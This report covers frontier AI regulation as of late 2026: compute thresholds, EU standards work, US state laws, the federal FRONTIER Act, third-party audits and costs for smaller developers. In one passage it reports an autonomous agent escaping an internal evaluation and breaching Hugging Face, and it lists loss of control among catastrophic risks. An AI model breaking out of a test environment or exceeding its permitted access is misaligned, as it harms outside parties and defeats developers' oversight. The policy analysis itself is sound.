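# Safety standards and third-party audits for frontier AI, and whether smaller developers can comply

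## Frontier AI, its developers and the laws that now apply to them

Frontier AI regulation governs the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies train these models at great expense on very large collections of text, images and code, and the models can write, program, analyse and act for users across many subjects. Until 2025, companies in the United States and Europe largely decided for themselves how to test the models and what to publish about them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require the companies to manage the gravest risks and to show how they do it. A federal bill is before Congress.

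### Frontier models and the companies that train them

The US laws define a frontier model as a foundation model (one that learns from broad data and serves many purposes) trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also count operations used in later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and a company would become a "frontier developer" as soon as it began training such a model. The number of operations, known as training compute, is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it in advance, whereas a model's dangerous abilities are unknown until someone tests for them.

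Training a frontier model is expensive because it takes so many calculations. A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of text (a token), software compares the prediction with the real text, and every parameter is adjusted slightly to reduce the error. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six operations per parameter per token, with two for the prediction and four for the correction. A model with one trillion parameters, all used for each of 17 trillion tokens, needs about 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second on such work. The training run would need about 32,000 of these chips for three months and, at a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, would cost about $140 million.

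That pays for one successful run. Smaller experiments, failed attempts, further training, data and salaries cost extra. Developers keep spending because a model's prediction error falls fairly predictably as compute grows, but each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. Frontier models therefore become more expensive to train even as the price of a fixed amount of compute falls. That falling price also makes a threshold of 10^26 operations cheaper to cross every year. One House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would instead use a threshold based on money, covering systems whose training costs over $100 million at US cloud prices and whose operators earn enough from them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

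At the end of 2026, the best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their heads and the chief executive of chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI regulation with President Donald Trump in September, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also train very capable models and release many of them with open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the models' parameters. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders can often only estimate which models cross the legal threshold.

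The US laws concentrate on catastrophic risk. The Illinois statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists the three ways this can happen under the statute: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a grave crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. The EU's term, systemic risk, is broader and also covers harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

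### The four steps of a compliance regime

Product-safety regimes commonly have four steps: a standard, documentation, outside verification and review by a regulator. An electric kettle sold in Europe can go through all four.

Engineers on a standards committee first set the safety requirements for a kettle, such as how hot the handle may become, how much current may leak to the casing, and what must happen when someone switches the kettle on empty. The manufacturer designs the kettle to meet them. It assembles a technical file with circuit diagrams, a risk analysis and test results, signs a declaration that the kettle conforms, and keeps the papers for ten years. A testing laboratory can then boil the kettle dry and measure the leakage itself. European law does not require this step for kettles, but some manufacturers pay for it because buyers look for the laboratory's mark. Finally, a national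 market surveillance authority may take a kettle from a shop, demand the file, and order a recall if the kettle is dangerous.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements by regulation. Large developers would publish a frontier AI framework describing their protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report with each new model, stating its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments.

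Each year, an outside auditor would conduct a compliance audit to check whether a large developer did what the law and its own framework require. The very largest developers would also need an adequacy assessment, which judges whether the framework, if followed, reduces risk enough. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, would carry out this assessment. As a final step, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

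An electric kettle is easier to audit than an AI model. A laboratory can test one kettle to represent all the others from the production line, and it has an agreed way to measure leakage current. A model can respond safely to one wording of a request and dangerously to another, and its developer may change it after release. Much of what an AI auditor needs to see is also in internal records that the developer has commercial and security reasons to guard.

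### Who does the checking, and what they check

A product's maker, a customer or an independent third party can assess it. If the product is a kettle, the maker's own engineers might test it, which is called self-assessment. A supermarket chain might inspect the factory before placing an order, or a laboratory with no stake in the sale might assess the kettle.

The choice of auditor matters for AI because the harm can fall on outsiders. A developer's staff know the model best, but their employer loses money if they find a reason to delay it. A bank that tests a chatbot before buying it has good reason to check for errors and leaks of its own data, but much less reason to check whether a stranger could use the same model to design a pathogen, since most of the victims would be neither the bank nor its clients. The remaining option is a third party, who starts with the least knowledge of the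 model and whom the developer usually pays.

The September accord relied largely on voluntary measures, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that wants the law to require audits of all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful.

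Evaluating a model is also different from auditing a company. An evaluator gives the model tasks and records what it can do. An auditor reads records, interviews staff and tests internal controls to learn what the company did. An incident from July 2026 illustrates the difference. OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share open-source AI. The breach began inside an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released, Broadband Breakfast reported. The evaluation gave strong evidence of what the model could do, but it did not establish whether OpenAI had isolated the test properly, who had approved it or how quickly staff noticed the escape. An auditor would examine those questions, and a company could fail on all of them even if its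 model had a perfect evaluation score.

Under the Illinois law, a developer's transparency report must state how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing the model, and the annual audit covers the company's compliance and internal controls.

### The laws and their status

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train them, as set out in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risks.

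California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It also requires reports of serious incidents and protects whistleblowers, but it does not require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

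New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires safety disclosures and incident reports similar to California's and creates an oversight office within New York's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

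Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must begin filing disclosure statements with the state. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies on such laws, suggest a trial audit before then.

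The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, is not yet law. As introduced, it would require annual compliance audits of large developers and continuing IVO assessment of the very largest. It would also displace much of the state legislation on the same subjects.

### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

H.R. 9925 began as the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observed that the draft's rules for frontier models closely tracked the three state laws. The draft also covered research funding, teacher training and workforce programmes, and as a single bill it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee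 this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the two representatives therefore split it up. The House Science Committee approved the bills in its field in July.

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee. The revision won over some critics of the June draft, including Purser, who praised the bill's auditing provisions and its narrower override of state law in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

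Progress then slowed. In August one of the sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pushed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After the Hugging Face breach, he also wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and, if Congress combined the various AI bills, a floor vote in December. News coverage up to 4 December mentions no such hearing.

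Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, which changed the bargaining. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised section-by-section summary without the bill text. The revision would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counted this change among a series of setbacks for the industry's campaign for a single national standard. The revision would also expand independent verification, allow federal officials to order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

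Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same report describes new disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

H.R. 9925 will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first, so the revised version will probably have to be introduced as a new bill. On 4 December the Associated Press reported no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas could be included in final legislation. The July text is still the only complete version, and its details may not be kept.

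### The problem of smaller developers

No company that trains a model with 10^26 operations is small in the ordinary sense, since the training run alone costs on the order of $100 million. But these companies' revenues vary widely. Under the July text, the annual audit would apply to a company with little more than $50 million in revenue if it had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. Google, which takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, would face the same audit and also an IVO. Some compliance work costs about the same whatever a company earns, so it is a greater burden on companies with less revenue.

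*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made a similar point about inconsistent state rules at a panel on 1 December. His association represents some of the largest technology companies, which have their own reasons to want lighter rules, but that doesn't make the point wrong. The cheapest regime would let each company write its own plan and check its own work, and the public would then have to take the company's word for the result. Legislators now have to work out whether smaller firms can meet rules strict enough to be effective.

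## How safety standards for AI models are written

A safety standard turns a broad legal duty, such as reducing catastrophic risk, into things a developer can do and an auditor can check. Legislators can get one in four ways: ask a standards body to write it, as they do for products such as kettles; have independent experts draft a code of practice; tell a government agency to set minimum requirements; or let each developer write its own framework. The EU uses standards bodies for systems that its AI Act calls high-risk and a code of practice for general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois rely on developers' own frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would have an agency set minimum requirements for such frameworks.

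### The standards committee: JTC 21

The EU Act classes an AI system as high-risk based on its use, for example in recruitment, credit assessment or critical infrastructure, rather than its capability. The Act sets out what such a system must achieve and leaves the technical detail to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write the AI standards.

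The formal process starts with a request from the European Commission. In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was published in the EU's Official Journal, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, according to a timeline in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). National bodies then appoint experts, who draft the text in working groups and must reach consensus. Seven Commission officials observe the work. They explain the law and comment on drafts but cannot vote or draft text, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

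A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body, and then normally to a formal vote of the national members. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation. The EU's Court of Justice treats cited standards as part of EU law, so a private committee is in effect drafting legal text.

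The committee could not simply adopt an existing international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. The Commission considered it for the Act's article on quality management but found it unsuitable, partly because ISO management standards treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. A company could manage risk well in the ISO sense and still sell a recruitment tool that discriminates.

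JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline, and the Commission moved it to August 2026. The committee's secretariat blamed the delay on the novelty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. About a dozen officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025 and found faults in the level of technical detail and in how the standards fitted together.

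In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the plan. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry went well, the members would skip the formal vote, and the committee would address enquiry comments in the next edition.

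Several committee members objected that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would undermine consensus, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS. The treatment of comments seems a more serious problem for small companies. A firm that cannot send anyone to years of meetings can best influence the text by commenting at the enquiry, but under the fast track its comment might change nothing until after the first edition has taken legal effect.

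In July 2026 the EU then postponed the high-risk obligations themselves, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. None of the standards had been published by 10 July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The quality-management standard had passed its formal vote, and the Danish body expected it to be published that summer. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and taxonomy were in public consultation. Drafts on bias and data quality, two of the fast-tracked subjects, were not due for consultation until September, which made the year-end target look doubtful.

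None of this work sets a standard for frontier models. The Commission's request covers only the articles on high-risk systems, and the duties of general-purpose model providers are elsewhere in the Act. The Act also allows for a harmonised standard on those duties, but JTC 21's programme does not include one. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations of every kind. In May 2026, NIST widened the scope of its AI consortium and called for new members, CIO Dive reported. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they use widely accepted national, international and industry practices, which would probably cover NIST and ISO documents indirectly.

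### The expert-drafted code

The EU chose a faster method for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, reduce it by technical means, and govern it. About 1,000 participants joined, including model developers, academics, small businesses and civil society groups, and the experts also held separate workshops with the developers. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and released the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The Commission and the member states then endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance.

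The whole process took about ten months. It could move faster than JTC 21 because the chairs drafted the text. They had to listen to objections, but they did not need national delegations to agree on every clause. The drawback was that a handful of people decided which objections counted.

Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which commits a company to a written risk framework, among other things. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the Act.

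### Agency minimums and developers' own frameworks

An agency can set standards without consensus or signatures. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, and would review them at least once a year. The Under Secretary would follow the ordinary federal procedure of publishing a proposal, inviting comments from anyone, and considering them before issuing a final rule, which opponents could challenge in court.

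The bill lists subjects that the rules must cover, including how a developer sets its risk thresholds, tests models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the model's parameters from theft and responds to incidents. It does not set any thresholds itself. Developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment. That would give them about six months to work with the final rules if a newly created office finished on time, though JTC 21's record suggests it might not.

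Australia plans to go further. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would make its AI Standards mandatory for frontier companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there is not yet any draft legislation or threshold for deciding which companies are covered.

Developers themselves have written the most detailed rules for frontier models. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, when a model reaches a set capability threshold, the company must strengthen its security and its controls on use. OpenAI has a similar Preparedness Framework, and in May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code.

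A company can write such a document quickly, fit it to its own models, and revise it later. The FRONTIER Act would allow revisions as long as a large developer published a justification within 30 days of any material change. Two companies could set very different thresholds for the same danger and both pass a compliance audit, because the auditor would check each company against its own document. The more specific the agency's minimum requirements were, the more they would narrow that gap.

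### Rules that prescribe and rules that set an outcome

A prescriptive rule specifies what a developer must do. It might require the developer to run a particular set of 500 biology questions and withhold the model if it answers more than 60 per cent correctly. Under an outcome standard, the developer chooses how to achieve a required result, such as an acceptable level of risk.

European standards bodies tend to write prescriptive standards. The Commission uses a checklist to assess whether harmonised standards set clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether other people can reproduce the tests. This suits a small company, which can tell exactly what it has to do and when it has complied. But fixed tests become outdated quickly in this field, because the questions may leak into training data, or the main danger may become models running laboratory equipment rather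 than answering questions.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argued that neither traditional regulators nor standard-setters were likely to adapt fast enough. Ball proposed that government authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers who opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Competition could also reward the most lenient body, a danger he acknowledged and tried to guard against.

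The FRONTIER Act would similarly let an applicant for an IVO licence propose its own benchmarks and methods, but the applicant would need the Under Secretary to find them adequate. Every IVO would have the same target, an acceptable level of mitigation, which the bill defines as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each.

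A hypothetical case shows how much the test leaves undecided. Suppose a new model is expected to produce $8 billion in benefits over a year, and the feared catastrophe is an engineered epidemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the order of magnitude that US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, the loss would be $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the probability of the epidemic that year is below 0.08 per cent ($8 billion divided by $10 trillion), or 1 in 1,250.

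| Assumptions | Expected benefit | Yearly probability | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic assessor | $8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Pass |
| Pessimistic assessor | $8 billion | 1 in 500 | $20 billion | Fail |
| Pessimistic, but new safeguards remove 90% of the risk | $8 billion | 1 in 5,000 | $2 billion | Pass |
| Pessimistic, and the safeguards remove only half | $8 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Fail |
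| Optimistic, but existing models already provide 90% of the benefit | $0.8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Fail |

The two assessors' estimates differ by a factor of 20, which is not much for an event that has never happened. Experience could not settle the difference in time, because it would take about 3,750 catastrophe-free years of operating comparable models to be 95 per cent confident, from a clean record alone, that the probability is below 1 in 1,250. Evaluations help with parts of the estimate, such as whether the model can give useful instructions and how often its safeguards fail. Assessors still have to rely largely on judgement to estimate how many people would try to start an epidemic and how many of them could do the laboratory work.

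The last row of the table depends on a legal question. The bill refers to the anticipated benefits "of a frontier model" and doesn't specify whether to subtract what people could already get from an older one. It also doesn't set a dollar value for a life. At $10 million each, 51 deaths count as $510 million, so on a literal reading the model in the example would pass even if it were certain to cause one such incident. Benefits also grow with the number of users, so the test would allow more risk from a popular model than from an equally dangerous one with few customers. The Under Secretary could fix some of these problems through the minimum requirements for assessments. Without such rules, the result would depend largely on the assessor's assumptions.

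### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

The largest developers want to help write the standards. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* called for a national framework built on the state laws and for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The same month, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed independent evaluation and giving the government power to block dangerous releases.

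The most practical criticism came from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which argues that the obligations in OpenAI's blueprint have to be met in sequence and have prerequisites the blueprint does not state. Severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits all rely on methods that do not yet exist. The objection applies equally to the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline, since setting a date for an audit does not ensure that researchers will have found a reliable measurement by then.

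In September, after the Hugging Face breach, both companies went further. OpenAI set out its position on the 9th in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, limited to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. It endorsed two California bills: SB 813, which would set up a process for designating independent assessors, and AB 1405, which would register AI auditors and require them to be independent. It also said it would begin voluntary standards with other laboratories, with or without government support, starting with the monitoring of models for misaligned behaviour. These standards would complement binding rules, not replace them.

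In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps (Amodei, 2026). Each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could check training processes as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessment, testing and auditing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

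Agreements among competitors raise antitrust problems, so Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially when the company then winning the race had suggested it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* went further and alleged that the plan would mainly serve established firms.

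In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. His model was FINRA, the private authority that oversees American brokers, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. By late September, the three companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI on their own, though they had first wanted federal oversight, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* reported (Stan, 2026). Their plan differs from FINRA in an important way, because FINRA's rules generally need a federal regulator's approval and most brokers must join it by law.

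The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, explain how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments and certify auditors. 李 gives these details in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, citing a report by the technology news site The Information. The organisers planned to start the authority at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. They had not decided who could join, whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. They did not expect Meta and many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry feared that these developers would have little say in how the standards were written.

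Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, had already made the same complaint. According to CNA, he accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them". In November Cohere signed the Paris Call, a declaration whose signatories promise to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic among the other signatories and notes that Google and Meta did not sign. Cohere therefore does not seem to object to common standards as such.

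### Who can afford a seat

Committee work is slow and unpaid. Suppose an engineer costs an employer €150,000 a year and spends one day a week on JTC 21. Over the five years since the committee began, that time would have cost the employer €150,000 before travel. A company with thousands of engineers would hardly notice, but a ten-person start-up would give up 2 per cent of its working time to write standards that its competitors could use without having helped.

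Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI standards. The Commission responded by citing a questionnaire, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is better evidence than the complainant's impression, but it is not conclusive. JTC 21's membership list omits employers, the Commission has no official statistics, and an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients. A head count is also weak evidence of who has time to write the drafts.

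Small companies have a formal role through Small Business Standards, an association that represents them and leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives it about €1.65 million a year, and gives three other bodies, which represent consumers, the environment and trade unions, about €2.6 million between them. That money has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. Even with this funding, these organisations told the Commission's evaluators that the length of the process and the cost of taking part were among their main difficulties.

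Federal rulemaking would probably be the cheapest process for a small frontier developer to influence. The developer could submit one written comment, which the agency would have to consider, without sending staff to every meeting or needing an invitation from its largest competitors.

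## Which developers the rules cover

Legislators must decide which developers have to follow a standard. If the threshold is too low, companies with harmless models have to pay for frameworks and audits, and if it is too high, a dangerous model can escape scrutiny. The EU and US laws all start with training compute, and the US laws then apply financial thresholds to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

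| Law | Models covered | Developers with heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk duties) | More than 10^25 operations | No test of company size |
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | Large: more than $500 million in revenue a year |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | More than 10^26 operations | Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
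| FRONTIER Act as introduced | More than 10^26 operations | Very large: more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

The European line creates only a presumption, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, based on other evidence such as test results or the number of business users.

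California's law became the model for New York's and Illinois's. The California bill originally set a revenue threshold of $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. New York's law at first exempted models that cost less than $100 million in compute and covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Illinois uses California's two figures, according to the law firm Cooley. In all three states, every frontier developer has some duties, but only large developers must publish a framework and, in Illinois, hire an auditor each year.

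The federal bill would cover much smaller businesses. Its revenue threshold of $50 million over 36 months averages about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of the state figure. But the developer would also have to spend $1 billion on AI over the same period, or about $28 million a month.

### What each measure misses

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three reasons for using compute to set the threshold. Compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, it is fairly easy to define and verify, and a high threshold automatically exempts developers who can't afford large training runs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers know before training which rules will apply. However, compute is a rough proxy for capability and does not reflect how many people use a model.

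Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an auditor, but it says little about danger, because a laboratory can train a frontier model on investors' money and sell nothing. A threshold based on AI spending would cover that laboratory, though AI spending is harder to define than revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI development of any kind, so a carmaker's work on self-driving software would count towards the $1 billion threshold even if its language models were a sideline.

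Capability is closest to what legislators care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on broad capability tests. But developers can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, and people disagree about which tests to trust. A general test can also miss a model that is weak at most tasks but dangerous at one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that if a dangerous capability triggered the rules, developers would also have a reason not to look for it.

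Rules based on training compute also need someone other than the developer, such as the data centre's operator, who can confirm the figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is exempt or breaking the law. A compute threshold has the same weakness without outside confirmation.

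### Five invented firms

The five companies below all offer their models in the EU and the United States. The revenue and spending figures include affiliates.

| Firm | Largest model (operations) | Revenue last year | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $5 million | $10 million | $4 billion |
| Mid-sized developer | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $350 million | $2 billion |
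| Industrial giant | 1.2 × 10^26 | $80 billion | $240 billion | $600 million |
| Regional developer | 5 × 10^25 | $700 million | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Market leader | 3 × 10^27 | $30 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion |

In the next table, "basic duties" means publishing a transparency report with each new model and reporting serious incidents.

| Firm | EU AI Act | California and New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
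|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Mid-sized developer | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties | Basic duties | Basic duties, framework, annual audit |
| Industrial giant | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties, framework | Basic duties, framework, annual audit | Basic duties |
| Regional developer | Systemic-risk duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | None | None | None |
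| Market leader | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties, framework | Basic duties, framework, annual audit | Basic duties, framework, annual audit, IVO assessment |

Illinois would require the industrial giant, but not the mid-sized developer, to hire an auditor because the giant is rich, although AI is a small part of its business. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would do the reverse because the mid-sized developer spends more than three times as much on AI. The federal test follows the likely source of the risk more closely, but it also imposes the cost of an audit on the company less able to pay.

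The research laboratory does not have to be audited anywhere in the United States, even though it spends $4 billion and trains a model as large as the mid-sized developer's. The FRONTIER Act's tiers cover only developers that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. This is the largest gap in the federal tiers. Replacing "both" with "either" would close it, but would also cover companies that meet only the revenue test. If the laboratory used its model only internally, it would not have to publish a transparency report either, because that duty starts when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report serious incidents.

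The regional developer is the only one of the five with no duties in the United States. In Europe it has the same systemic-risk duties as the market leader, whose largest model took 60 times as much compute. It could try to rebut the presumption, but it would first have to assemble the evidence.

### How many models and companies are above each line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. They came from 12 developers, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Huawei and Aramco, a giant Saudi oil company with a small AI programme. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached that level. It estimates that only two of the 33 took more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

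That list stops in mid-2025 and is certainly out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. When Epoch AI last summarised its findings, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and training compute had been growing roughly fivefold a year. If that pace continued for the 17 months from Grok 4's release in July 2025 to December 2026, the largest runs grew about tenfold, to roughly 5 × 10^27 operations, or 50 times the US threshold.

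The number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models, because one developer can train many models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems. There is no official list, but the FRONTIER Act would create one by requiring large developers to file disclosure statements and the Under Secretary to publish the developers' names.

The very large tier may not be much smaller than that group. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing alone in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. That would take it past the $10 billion line in two years. Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI are probably above the line too. If so, the tier would exempt mid-sized developers but hardly distinguish among the leaders.

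### Capable models trained with less compute

A threshold of 10^26 operations made most sense when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could then track chips and energy to see which companies were scaling up, and could roughly predict what the next model would be able to do.

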